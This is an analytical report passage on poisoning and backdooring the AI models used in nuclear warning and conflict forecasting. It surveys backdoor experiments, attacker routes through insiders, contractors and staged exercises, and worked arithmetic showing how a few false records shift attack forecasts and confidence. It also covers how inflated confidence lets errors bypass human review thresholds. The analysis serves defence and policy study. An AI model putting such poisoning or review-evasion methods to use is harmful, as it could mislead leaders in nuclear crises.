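The models that interpret missile-warning data would work on sensor readings more than on text. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of radar images of military vehicles to test an alternative to a neural network. Their model identified eight types of vehicle with 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers then altered one background pixel in every image so that its brightness indicated the type of vehicle. The model came to rely on that pixel, and its accuracy on clean images fell to 93 per cent. When they altered the whole background instead, accuracy fell to 82 per cent.

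All the labels were correct, and the altered backgrounds looked almost the same as the originals. On test images with the same alterations, both models still scored above 99 per cent. A developer who set aside part of the poisoned collection for testing would have concluded that the model was excellent. But few attackers could alter every image in a collection, and the study does not show the effect of altering only some.

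Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, tested smaller amounts of poison on a model that detects cars and people in thermal infrared images. The trigger was a patch that looked like a warm or cold object and made the model mistake a car for a person. On a public collection of 13,460 images, the attack succeeded 53 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The success rate rose to 85 per cent with 2 per cent poison and 98 per cent with 20 per cent. The 1 per cent attack used at most about 135 poisoned images, fewer poisoned examples than any successful attack in the language-model studies.

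The researchers also put a real heated object in a car park and at a road junction, and the trigger worked 94 to 98 per cent of the time. These tests used only about 1,300 images each, apparently from the same few scenes, so the rates might be lower in unfamiliar places. Satellite-image classifiers are also vulnerable in principle. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), a survey, describes backdoors in them, including one method that makes the trigger invisible to people.

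An attacker might do better to alter the inputs to a finished model than to poison its training data. Strom (2021) compared the two approaches in 10,000 trials on simulated data in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the Marine Corps' staff college. To make a simple classifier misjudge a chosen point, an attacker who could poison only one training example had to change it about 165 times as much as an attacker who altered the point itself. The data had only two dimensions, so the ratio is weak evidence about real images, and an attacker with many poisoned examples could make smaller changes to each. Altering inputs also has to work at the moment of use, whereas an attacker can plant a backdoor years earlier and use it repeatedly.

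### What carries over to small military datasets

All of these experiments used simulated data or data that the researchers could alter freely, so any conclusion about nuclear systems is an inference. The numbers are the least transferable part, because datasets on conflict are small. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that they contain hundreds of examples at best, and 250 poisoned records would be most of a set of 400. In a set of 300, the 3 per cent that harmed the film-review classifier would be only nine records, and whether nine would be enough depends on the model and the task. Pallakonda and colleagues needed 750 poisoned examples, so a small dataset might not hold enough to teach a language model a complicated hidden action. But the infrared results suggest that a simpler error in recognising objects could take far less poison.

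Anyone can publish a web page that a language model's developer may later collect, but an outsider would find it much harder to add a record to a classified archive. People can also examine each record in a small collection, which would catch crude poison such as a mislabeled picture.

Software can check whether a chemical record describes a possible molecule. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) found that such checks could reject many poisoned records, but all the records from one attack passed because its designers had built them to satisfy the rules. A military archive that accepted only physically plausible missile tracks would have the same weakness, and accurate records of exercises would pass any such check.

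Strom found that an attacker who knew only the general pattern of the training data did considerably worse than one who had the data. Secrecy would help the defender more against targeted poison, which usually has to suit a particular model, than against a backdoor, since Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design or later training. Secrecy could still prevent the attacker from checking whether the poison had worked.

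The reassuring results on images may not apply to warning data. The upper limits that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated hold only for a large dataset in which unusual clean examples matter little. Unusual examples may be the most important ones in a collection of launches or crises, where a filter that removed everything far from the average could discard the only recording of an unfamiliar missile.

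The language-model results apply most directly when armed forces adapt a model that a company has already trained on web text. Even if officers curated their own few thousand documents perfectly, a backdoor might remain, because Hu and colleagues' backdoors survived several stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues reported a 92.7 per cent success rate, but they gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt ran the command. The rate is therefore less alarming than it sounds for a nuclear crisis, where an attacker who needed a backdoor to work at a particular moment might get only one attempt.

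## How false training data could reach a nuclear system

In the poisoning experiments, researchers put the false examples into the training data themselves, but a real attacker would first have to find a way to get them there. There is no public case of anyone poisoning a model used in nuclear command, so the possible routes can only be inferred from how armed forces collect data and from incidents elsewhere.

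### Routes into the data

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Public cases |
|---|---|---|
| Staged behaviour | None, only forces that the other side watches | Human analysts misled; no known case with a model |
| Open sources | The ability to publish | Propaganda placed where models may learn from it |
| Commercial models | The company's training data, which may include the open web | Research demonstrations; no known case in a military model |
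| Contractors and labelling | A job at a supplier, or a way into its network | Tampering with software; no known case with military labels |
| Synthetic data | The simulator's code or settings | None known |
| Insiders | A security clearance and permission to change data | Theft of secrets; no known poisoning |
| Conventional systems | A less protected database that shares data with a nuclear system | Accidental errors; no known poisoning |

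A state that stages exercises for an adversary's satellites can add examples to the adversary's archive without access to its computers. These examples could have a large influence, because most of the available training data comes from peacetime, when a state can choose what to show, as *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023) points out. Such displays have misled people before. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise.

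False material in open sources can reach both models and the people who check them. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that has placed manipulated content in several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later collect that text to train language models. Analysts use many of the same sources, so an analyst checking a poisoned model's claim might find the same falsehood and take it as confirmation. The case does not show that this material has changed a military model.

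Commercial models could carry such material into armed forces that never collected it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that the rush to use large general-purpose models in defence has lowered the safety and security standards that military systems normally have to meet. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) goes further, saying that adversaries are already poisoning models that defence analysts rely on. It cites evidence of hostile content in the training data of widely used models, but concedes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

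Contractors are often easier to attack than the governments they work for. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SolarWinds, an American software company. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which federal agencies had installed. A person hired to label satellite images could use a simpler method, such as marking certain missile launchers as lorries. This would be easier with unclassified images, because workers need security clearances to label secret ones.

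One change to a simulator could affect every example of synthetic data it produces. If someone shortened the engine's burn time in a simulator of a new missile, 10,000 simulated launches would all contain the same error, and a model trained on them might reject the real missile because its engine burned longer than in the simulations. A test launch could expose that error, but it couldn't expose one planted in a simulator of political crises.

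Insiders could do the most precise damage. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, considers how the United States might poison other countries' military AI. Conti judges that recruiting an engineer working on the adversary's system would be the hardest and riskiest method, but the most likely to succeed. Spies have reached secrets about nuclear command before. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) reports that Warsaw Pact officials learned through espionage of Canopy Wing, an American programme to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. However, stealing a document is easier than altering a dataset, because the thief does not have to get a change past colleagues who use the data.

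Conventional forces have far more sensors, users and suppliers than nuclear command does. Wehsener and colleagues expect that new nuclear command systems may have closer links with conventional ones, which would give false data more ways to reach nuclear systems. In a similar way, though by accident, the outdated record behind the Minab strike passed from an intelligence agency's data into another command's target coordinates. The Pentagon is working to collect and clean data for its models, and Breaking Defense has reported a warning that an adversary might target that data.

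### Does isolation protect nuclear systems?

Nuclear command networks are among the hardest in the world to attack. Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to them and controlling them covertly "cannot be overstated". An attacker would need long reconnaissance, specialists who understood the other side's equipment, rehearsals to convince commanders that the operation would work, and then a way to see from outside whether it was succeeding. Lindsay compares such an operation to Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and its target was a fuel plant, not a working nuclear force.

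Secrecy and slow procurement also make poisoning harder. An outsider may not know what kind of model a nuclear command uses or when its developers will next train it. Where missile warning still relies on written rules, there is no training data to poison.

Isolating a system keeps attackers out but does not correct false data that staff bring in. Someone has to supply the system with images, intelligence reports or a ready-made model, and an adversary may have influenced any of these years earlier. Hershkovitz argues that a poisoning operation may not need to breach a classified system, since leaving corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it may be enough. Slow procurement can help the attacker, because a poisoned model would stay in service longer. Newer systems that developers retrain in service, as the Defense Innovation Unit prefers, would also change more often.

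Wehsener and colleagues also cite Stuxnet, but as evidence that a system without an outside connection is still vulnerable. The case supports both sides, because the software reached isolated machines, but at great cost, and it interfered with industrial controls rather than training data.

Isolation makes it much harder to plant an error that an attacker could count on in a war, but it does less to prevent errors that nobody, including the attacker, can control. An outsider can cheaply publish false reports or stage an exercise, but cannot see whether the other side's developers used the data or what their model learned from it. An insider could see both, but would have to get past the protections Lindsay describes.

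### The alarm of November 1979

False data can also come from inside an isolated system. On 9 November 1979, a test program simulating a Soviet missile attack was running on NORAD's computers, and its output appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically sent the same warning to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what followed in a memo to President Carter that accompanies Odom's White House cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the alerting procedures. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, noticed inconsistencies.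 They had direct links to the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing.

According to Brown, officials concluded less than six minutes after the first alert that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Even six minutes is 40 per cent of the flight time of a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 15 minutes.

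Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, states that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had ordered any increase in their alert level. The memo is probably the better evidence because it dates from the month of the alarm, although as defence secretary Brown had reason to sound reassuring. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

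Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, a story that the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Investigators ran tests for four months but could not reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records that a separate $16 million test centre followed, so that programmers no longer had to test software on the live system.

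The episode reassured Brown because people had compared the warning with independent sensors and rejected it. But GAO told a congressional hearing in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false warnings of that period. Those warnings also included two caused by a faulty computer chip in June 1980.

In the 1979 alarm, false data went straight to a display. This was not data poisoning, because there was no trained model to corrupt and nobody is known to have intended the error. A poisoned model would misread genuine sensor data. Officers could still catch the mistake by checking the raw readings, as they did in 1979, if their screens showed those readings and they had time.

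The same accident could contaminate training data today if an archive stored the simulated messages along with the real ones. A careful clerk would correctly label that day "no attack", and a model trained on the archive might learn to classify 200 incoming missiles as "no attack" too.

### What an attacker would want

McDonnell and colleagues consider it plausible that manipulated training data in early-warning or decision-support systems could lead a leader to escalate. A false alarm is the most frightening result of poisoning, but few attackers would want one, because a state that convinced its rival that missiles were coming would probably be the target of the response.

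That danger would be smaller for a third party. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, imagine a state that uses hackers to release faked footage of a second country's commanders planning to attack a third. The footage enters the third country's AI-assisted intelligence system and provokes that country to escalate. This is input deception, but they add that manipulation during training could make a whole network of algorithms unreliable. Lindsay is sceptical of such plots because they require someone who expects to benefit from starting a nuclear war. Terrorists might, but Lindsay thinks groups without state backing are unlikely to have much ability to attack nuclear command.

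A government planning a first strike would have a clearer reason to poison its rival's warning system. If the system missed the launch, or took a few minutes longer to confirm it, the rival might lose the chance to fire its land-based missiles. Canopy Wing shows that at least one government has wanted to disrupt an adversary's nuclear command. But the rival's submarines could still retaliate, and the attacker would be staking its survival on sabotage it had probably been unable to test.

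Leaders might make that bet anyway. Lindsay warns that an attacker who overestimated the effect of its sabotage could take greater risks in a crisis, so even failed poisoning could make war more likely. If the sabotage succeeded, the attacker could not use it as a threat, because the other side would repair the system once it knew. The attacker would expect to do well in a war and the victim would still believe that its forces worked, so neither would see much need to compromise. Lindsay considers this the most dangerous of the ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear war, but stresses that all of them are very unlikely.

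A country preparing a surprise conventional attack might want its rival's model to treat troop movements as routine until the invasion began. The same error could hurt the attacker later. If the attacker dispersed its missiles openly to show that it was ready to retaliate, as governments sometimes do, a model that had learned to ignore dispersal might not pass on the warning.

Mistrust is probably the easiest result for an attacker to achieve. Wehsener and colleagues ran an exercise in which officials and AI researchers advised the leaders of fictional countries in a crisis. The players often asked how they could be certain that nobody had poisoned their systems, and worried that leaders might distrust a system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong. An attacker might therefore gain something from a convincing rumour of poisoning, without altering any data. Such doubt would help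 a leader faced with a false alarm, but it could also lead a frightened leader to disbelieve a report that no missiles were coming.

### Attacks on conventional systems that spill over

The best-developed public argument for poisoning an adversary's military AI is about conventional war. Conti proposes that the United States do it covertly, under the American law that governs intelligence operations. The president would have to approve the operation and Congress would have to be told. Poisoned models might fail to recognise American vehicles or misread the terrain. Conti also expects enemy commanders to stop trusting their software, which might make them hesitate or go back to slower human methods.

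Conti acknowledges that an adversary might keep using a damaged system and blame the United States if it killed civilians. The adversary might also retaliate in kind, and Conti thinks the United States is especially vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. The proposal is one officer's opinion, not official policy. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* says American forces are already doing something very similar, but offers no evidence of an actual operation.

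Conti includes command-and-control systems among the suitable targets but does not discuss nuclear weapons. To limit unintended harm, Conti recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Such triggers might contain the damage if the attacker knew every model that would learn from the poisoned data, but outsiders rarely know this.

A country might poison the images used to train an enemy's drones so that the drones mistake the country's conventional missile launchers for lorries. If the enemy also used those images to train a model to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, the model might overlook nuclear launchers that look similar. In peacetime, the enemy could then wrongly believe that no attack was being prepared. If it discovered the error during a war, it might fear that other parts of its warning system were failing too.

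Discovering poisoned data could be dangerous even if the data had never affected a nuclear system. Lindsay writes that a government that finds an attack on a network shared by its conventional and nuclear forces may take it for the first step of a nuclear strike. It may also fear losing the ability to use its weapons and feel pressure to use them while it can. Lindsay is writing about cyberattacks in general, but poisoned data in a shared archive would raise the same suspicion.

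A government's reaction would depend partly on how safe it thought its own system was. Johnson and Krabill report that Chinese analysts regard any intrusion into China's nuclear command network as highly escalatory, even one meant only for spying, whereas Russian analysts tend to see their network as more isolated. Russia might still be no more tolerant of an attack it discovered, since its doctrine, according to Wehsener and colleagues, treats any attack on the country's nuclear command system as a possible justification for using nuclear weapons. An attacker that had meant only to confuse drones would have to admit to the operation to explain this, and the victim would have little reason to believe the explanation.

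## How poisoning could distort a conflict timeline

Poisoned training data could mislead leaders in a crisis about how much time they have. A conflict timeline is an estimate of when events in a conflict happened or will happen. Four such estimates matter in a nuclear crisis, and false data could distort some much more easily than others.

### Four timelines

| Timeline | Invented example | Basis of the estimate | Exposure to poisoned training data |
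|---|---|---|---|
| Order of past events | The adversary dispersed its missiles two hours after American bombers took off | Time-stamped reports and images | Moderate, if a model dates or sorts the reports |
| Flight time of a detected missile | The warhead will land in 22 minutes | Measured position and speed, and gravity | Low |
| Time until an attack | The chance of an attack within a week is 3 per cent | Patterns in past crises | High |
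| Time left to decide | The president has six minutes | The estimates above, less the time needed to carry out an order | Depends on those estimates |

A mistake about when an event happened can change what it seems to mean. Suppose a model merges intelligence reports into one chronology, and it has learned from wrongly dated examples to place reports from one source three hours too early. The dispersal in the table would then appear to have come an hour before the bombers took off, and analysts might mistake a reaction to the bombers for preparations for an attack. They could find the error by checking the original time stamps.

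Flight time is much harder to corrupt, because a program that calculates a ballistic missile's path from the laws of motion has no training data to poison. The calculation is more prone to error while the engine is burning, because the program has to assume how long the burn will last. A learned model of missile types might supply that assumption, but radars would later measure the missile's actual speed. Weapons that manoeuvre in flight, such as cruise missiles, are less predictable.

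A forecast of how long a government will wait before it attacks has to rely on patterns in past behaviour, because no physical law determines the timing. Anyone who can alter the record of that behaviour can therefore change the forecast.

Errors in the other estimates carry over into the estimate of how much time is left to decide. After a launch, if the estimated flight time is wrong by three minutes, so is the estimate of the few minutes a president has to decide. Before a launch, leaders have to judge how long they can wait for better intelligence, and a poisoned forecast could throw that judgement off by weeks. Officers who expected an attack that week would also probably need less evidence to believe that one had begun.

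### The hazard rate

Statisticians use survival analysis to estimate the time until an event. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest estimate of this rate is the number of events divided by the total time during which they could have happened.

Suppose a record holds 40 mobilisations by one country, each lasting 10 days. Two ended in an attack on a neighbour and 38 ended peacefully. The attacks would have to be conventional, since there are no nuclear cases to use. The record contains 2 attacks in 400 days of mobilisation, so the hazard rate is 0.005 a day.

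The chance of getting through one day of a mobilisation without an attack is then 0.995, and the chance of getting through seven is 0.995 multiplied by itself seven times. For small daily risks, this is almost the same as exp(−7 × 0.005). The chance P of an attack within t days, at a hazard rate of h, is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−ht)

For seven days, P is 3.4 per cent. The chance of an attack reaches 50 per cent after 139 days (ln 2 divided by h), which is the median wait. *Attributing Hacks* (2016), which applies the method to hackers taking over websites, notes that the same equation describes nuclear decay. An old atom is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. The formula likewise assumes that the tenth day of a mobilisation is no more dangerous than the first.

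A learned model can instead let the hazard rate vary with the day and with circumstances, such as how many missiles have left their bases. *A General Machine Learning Framework for Survival Analysis* (2020) does this by treating the problem as Poisson regression, a standard way of predicting how many events will occur.

No mobilisation in the record lasted longer than 10 days, so the median wait of 139 days describes a hypothetical mobilisation that continues until the country attacks. It does not predict when an attack will come. Statisticians call a case censored if observation stops before the event occurs. *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (2023) gives the example of people who leave a study early. Standard methods assume that the reason for leaving is unrelated to when the event would have happened. That may be reasonable for a patient who moves to another city, but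 a mobilisation often ends because leaders have decided not to attack. A forecast that ignored this could mislead even if nobody had tampered with the record.

### Making an attack seem nearer or further away

An attacker could change the estimate in either direction.

| Record | Attacks | Days of mobilisation | Hazard rate per day | Chance of attack within 7 days | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
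| Original | 2 | 400 | 0.005 | 3.4 per cent | 139 days |
| With six false two-day episodes that end in attack | 8 | 412 | 0.0194 | 12.7 per cent | 36 days |
| With 40 staged ten-day mobilisations that end peacefully | 2 | 800 | 0.0025 | 1.7 per cent | 277 days |
| With one real attack relabelled as a peaceful ending | 1 | 400 | 0.0025 | 1.7 per cent | 277 days |

Six false episodes almost quadruple the hazard rate, while 40 staged mobilisations only halve it. The estimate is so sensitive to false attacks because the record contains only two real ones, too few to give a precise rate even without poisoning. An insider could halve the rate without any staged mobilisations by relabelling one of the two real attacks.

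Making an attack seem further away takes more examples than making it seem closer, but less access to the archive, because a country can stage mobilisations without attacking. To make an attack seem closer, it would have to insert false records of attacks into the archive. Anyone who compared a list of eight attacks with the historical record would probably notice six invented ones. They would be easier to hide among 10,000 simulated crises, but if 500 of those ended in attack, six more would raise the hazard rate by only about 1 per cent.

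The false episodes would also change when the danger seemed greatest. Suppose both real attacks came on the tenth day of a mobilisation, and a model estimates a separate hazard rate for the first two days. With the original record, that rate is zero. The false episodes would add six attacks in 92 days of observation (46 episodes of two days each), raising the estimated chance of an attack in the first two days to 12 per cent. Leaders who believed that estimate would feel they had to act within 48 hours.

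### What leaders might do with a wrong forecast

Suppose the neighbouring government plans to send its mobile missiles out of their bases if the chance of an attack within a week exceeds 10 per cent. It would keep them there under the original forecast of 3.4 per cent, but send them out under the poisoned forecast of 12.7 per cent. Dispersal would protect the missiles, but the other side might interpret it as preparation for an attack. Raising the alert level would have a similar effect and shorten the time needed to launch.

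A forecast 12.7 per cent chance of attack that week would be a poor reason to strike first, because an attack would still be unlikely and a strike on a nuclear-armed country would risk retaliation. Even a government with a small, exposed force would probably want other evidence. The more likely danger is that the government would respond to the forecast with smaller steps, then take the adversary's reaction as evidence that an attack was coming.

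A forecast that puts conflict too far in the future could delay precautions. Suppose the same government would send its submarines to sea if the forecast weekly risk reached 3 per cent. The original forecast would exceed that threshold, but the poisoned forecast of 1.7 per cent would not, so the submarines would stay in port, where an attacker could easily find them. Leaders would lose days of preparation if an attack came, though if none was coming, the error would do little harm and might prevent an unnecessary alert.

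Analysts would be more likely to notice a forecast that was too short, because the predicted attacks would repeatedly not happen. At a hazard rate of 0.0194 a day, 16 peaceful ten-day mobilisations in a row would have about a 4 per cent chance of occurring. Such a run would give analysts good reason to doubt the model, although it could take years to observe. Peaceful mobilisations would seem to confirm a forecast that was too long. Even an attack would not prove it wrong, since events with a 1.7 per cent probability sometimes happen.

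A government would find it difficult to work out why a forecast had suddenly changed. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that foreign interference in complex military AI can be hard to distinguish from a system failure. The government would also have to consider that the new forecast might be right.

### Two rivals reacting to each other

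The danger could grow if both sides used such forecasts. Suppose countries A and B each estimate the chance that the other will attack within a week. Each raises its readiness when its own forecast rises, and each treats the other's readiness as a sign of danger. A simple model of this is:

x = a + ry

y = b + rx

x is A's forecast and y is B's. The forecasts would be a and b if neither side reacted to the other, and r measures how strongly each forecast responds to the other. If r is below 1, the two forecasts converge, and x settles at (a + rb)/(1 − r²).

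With a and b both at 3.4 per cent and r at 0.5, each forecast settles at 6.8 per cent, so the countries' reactions alone double the apparent danger. If poisoned data then raise a to 12.7 per cent, A's forecast settles at 19.2 per cent and B's nearly doubles to 13 per cent, although nobody has touched B's data. If r is 1 or more, the forecasts keep rising until someone breaks the cycle. The equations are too simple for high probabilities because they don't cap forecasts at 100 per cent, but they show how an error in one country's data could alarm another.

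The strength of the reaction depends partly on the order of past events. If A's analysts see that B dispersed its missiles after A did, they may treat the dispersal as a response and give it less weight, which lowers r. If a corrupted chronology puts B's dispersal first, they may give it more weight. A small error in the timeline could therefore have a large effect on the forecast.

People may be less reactive than the model assumes. Kunertova argues that escalation will depend more on what happens on the ground, such as which targets are hit and how many people die, than on whether a system uses AI. At a workshop held for that study, most experts preferred to respond to an imagined drone attack in the Baltic region with diplomacy and electronic warfare. This gives some reason to expect leaders to start with measures that dampen the cycle, although the participants were not deciding in a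 real crisis and the scenario did not involve a forecast of nuclear attack.

### Experiments with poisoned forecasts

The changes to the mobilisation record would affect every forecast, so someone checking the model might notice them, whereas a backdoor would stay hidden until its trigger appeared. Researchers have tested backdoors in time-series forecasting, in which a model uses recent readings from several sensors to predict the next ones. None of these experiments uses nuclear or conflict data. But Saltini and colleagues suggest that AI could analyse time series from warning sensors to tell threats from normal activity, so similar models might be used in nuclear command.

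*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) described the first backdoor attack on this kind of forecasting. The attack inserted a short trigger followed by a false pattern at 3 per cent of the time steps in a dataset, in 30 per cent of the variables. The models used 12 past readings to predict the next 12. On a collection of road-traffic data, the average difference between the forecasts and the attacker's pattern was 35.6 for clean models and 17.5 for poisoned models that saw the trigger. Poisoning raised the error on normal inputs only from 17.3 to 18.2. The poisoned models could therefore follow the false pattern about as closely as they followed real traffic.

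The attack worked best at moments that a clean model already predicted badly. In a conflict record, crises would probably be among those moments, because they are rare and differ from one another.

In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the range of such attacks from 12 time steps to 720, which is 30 days of hourly readings. They tested six models on seven datasets of electricity, weather and exchange-rate data, mostly with forecasts of 96 steps. The forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by 0.288 on average, compared with 0.673 for the method of Lin and colleagues and about 0.72 for clean models, so the older method had little effect at that range. The newer attack weakened as the forecasts grew longer. It also requires far more access, because the attacker must control the whole training process as well as the data, which a dishonest training contractor could do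 but a country staging exercises could not. Further training on half of the clean data removed the backdoor almost entirely.

The experiment closest to moving an attack on a conflict timeline is in *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The attacker can choose when the false pattern starts, and can set a different time for each variable. Their example is a false traffic jam that appears in the forecast at one time on a motorway and at another on the side roads drivers would use to avoid it. On weather data, the forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by an average of 3.5, compared with 23.2 for the 2024 method.

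Later measurements cast doubt on how much of that result came from poisoning. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four published attacks on traffic, weather and electricity data. They counted an attack as successful if the forecast was closer to the attacker's pattern than to what actually happened. They also measured how often forecasts met this criterion without the trigger, since a forecast can resemble the pattern by chance.

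| Attack | Success with the trigger | Success without it | Difference | Same difference in models trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 79.5 per cent | 15.1 per cent | 64.4 points | 11.5 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 54.0 per cent | 35.5 per cent | 18.5 points | 20.7 points |

The trigger designed by Liu and colleagues had at least as large an effect on models that had never seen poisoned data as on poisoned ones, so most or all of its effect apparently came from input deception. The 2024 attack did depend on poisoning. There is therefore good evidence that poisoned data can change a forecast, but only weak evidence that they can move an event to a chosen time.

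Input deception can damage forecasts on its own. *INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering fewer than 10 per cent of the time steps raised a trained model's error to as much as 2.42 times its normal level.

Obioma and colleagues also proved that if a model minimises squared error, a trigger shifts its best possible forecast by the average change the attacker made to the outcomes that follow the trigger. This suggests how a backdoor in a timeline would work. Suppose false records date the attacks that follow a certain radio signal three, five and seven days too early. The model would learn to forecast an attack five days earlier whenever it detected the signal. Random changes that averaged zero would not shift the forecast.

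The attacker therefore has to repeat a consistent falsehood, and a defender can look for the repetition. Obioma and colleagues built a defence that compares suspicious readings with those from the same time on other days, then replaces the suspect sensor's target values with estimates from other sensors. It cut the 2024 attack's success rate from 79.5 to 13.8 per cent. But it relies on daily cycles and many related sensors, and a list of 40 mobilisations has neither. The defence was less precise on the weather data, which had only 21 variables, and flagged eight of them as suspicious when nobody had altered the data.

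### Experiments on the timing of single events

Time-series models predict a continuous stream of readings, whereas a launch forecast concerns one event that may never happen. *BadCLM* (2024) comes closer to that problem by describing a backdoor in a model that uses hospital records to predict whether patients will die during their stay. When the trigger was present, some versions predicted survival for patients who would die, and others predicted death for patients who would survive. Both succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy on normal records stayed at about 89 per cent. An attacker could therefore suppress or invent warnings equally well in that model, but it predicts only whether a patient will die, not when.

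*SurvAttack* (2024) alters patients' records so that a trained survival model misjudges how long they will live and ranks their risk incorrectly. This attack distorts predicted timing, but through input deception rather than poisoning. *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2025) presents an attack on models that predict when different types of events will occur. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses poisoning to hide backdoors in sequences of events, not to change the predicted time until a military attack.

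No published experiment seems to have poisoned a survival model's training data to make an event appear nearer or further away. The arithmetic of the mobilisation record suggests that very few false examples could be enough if real events were scarce. Researchers could test this with public records of conventional wars, without classified data.

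## How poisoning could corrupt estimates of uncertainty

A leader who receives a forecast needs to know how far to trust it. A 12.7 per cent chance of attack within a week would deserve more weight if it were based on hundreds of past mobilisations rather than a handful. Poisoned training data could make a forecast look better supported than it is, and some attacks change a model's stated confidence without changing its answers.

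### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if the events it rates at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the model's answers into bins by stated confidence. For each bin, the analyst finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

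ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |a(b) − c(b)|, summed over every bin b

N is the total number of answers and n(b) is the number in bin b. a(b) is the share of those answers that were right, and c(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 90 per cent confidence, 72 of them right, and 20 answers at 60 per cent, 8 of them right. The first bin has no gap between accuracy and confidence. The second has a gap of 20 percentage points and holds a fifth of the answers, so the error is 4 percentage points.

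A program that gave the long-run average chance of attack every day would have a low calibration error but would never warn anyone. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses the Brier score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration. The score is the average squared difference between the confidence of each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer at 95 per cent confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, while one at 60 per cent adds 0.36.

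Both measures require a true record of what happened. In the mobilisation example, 2 of 40 genuine episodes ended in attack, or 5 per cent. If someone poisons the archive by adding six false episodes that end in attack, the figure rises to 8 of 46, or 17 per cent. A model that gave every mobilisation a 17 per cent chance of ending in attack would then show no calibration error when its developers tested it on the poisoned archive.

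### Noise and lack of knowledge

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. One is noise in the world, as when a handwritten five looks exactly like the letter S and no amount of study will tell them apart. The other is lack of knowledge, as when someone who knows nothing about mushrooms cannot tell whether one is poisonous but could learn to.

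A launch forecast contains two kinds of uncertainty. Even a government that knew the hazard rate exactly could not say which mobilisation would end in attack. A real government also has to estimate the rate, and it has only two attacks to estimate it from. More data would reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. Poisoned examples look like more data, so they can make analysts think they know the rate better than they do.

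A model might give a 50 per cent chance of attack because about half of similar past crises led to one, or because its training data included no similar crisis. Leaders would have good reason to seek more intelligence in the second case, but they could not tell from the probability alone which case they faced.

### Why false certainty does more harm

Developers often set a confidence threshold below which a person has to check a model's answer. Suppose a warning system sends an officer every identification made with less than 90 per cent confidence. If the model mistakes a missile for a space launch with 60 per cent confidence, the officer examines the readings and may catch the error, but if its confidence is 97 per cent, the error passes without review.

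Ledda and colleagues note that an attacker could also raise the system's uncertainty estimates, so that it refers far more cases than people can examine. In a missile attack, a correct warning marked "uncertain" might use up several of the few minutes available. An uncertain answer can therefore also do harm, but it leaves people a chance to correct the mistake if they respond to the score as the designers intended.

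### Confidence intervals from a poisoned record

Statisticians express uncertainty about a rate as a confidence interval. If the records are genuine, a method for calculating 95 per cent intervals will produce one that contains the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. For a hazard rate, a common approximation divides and multiplies the estimate by the same factor:

factor = exp(1.96/√k)

Here k is the number of attacks in the record. The factor is 4 with two attacks and 2 with eight. The table applies this factor to the four versions of the mobilisation record.

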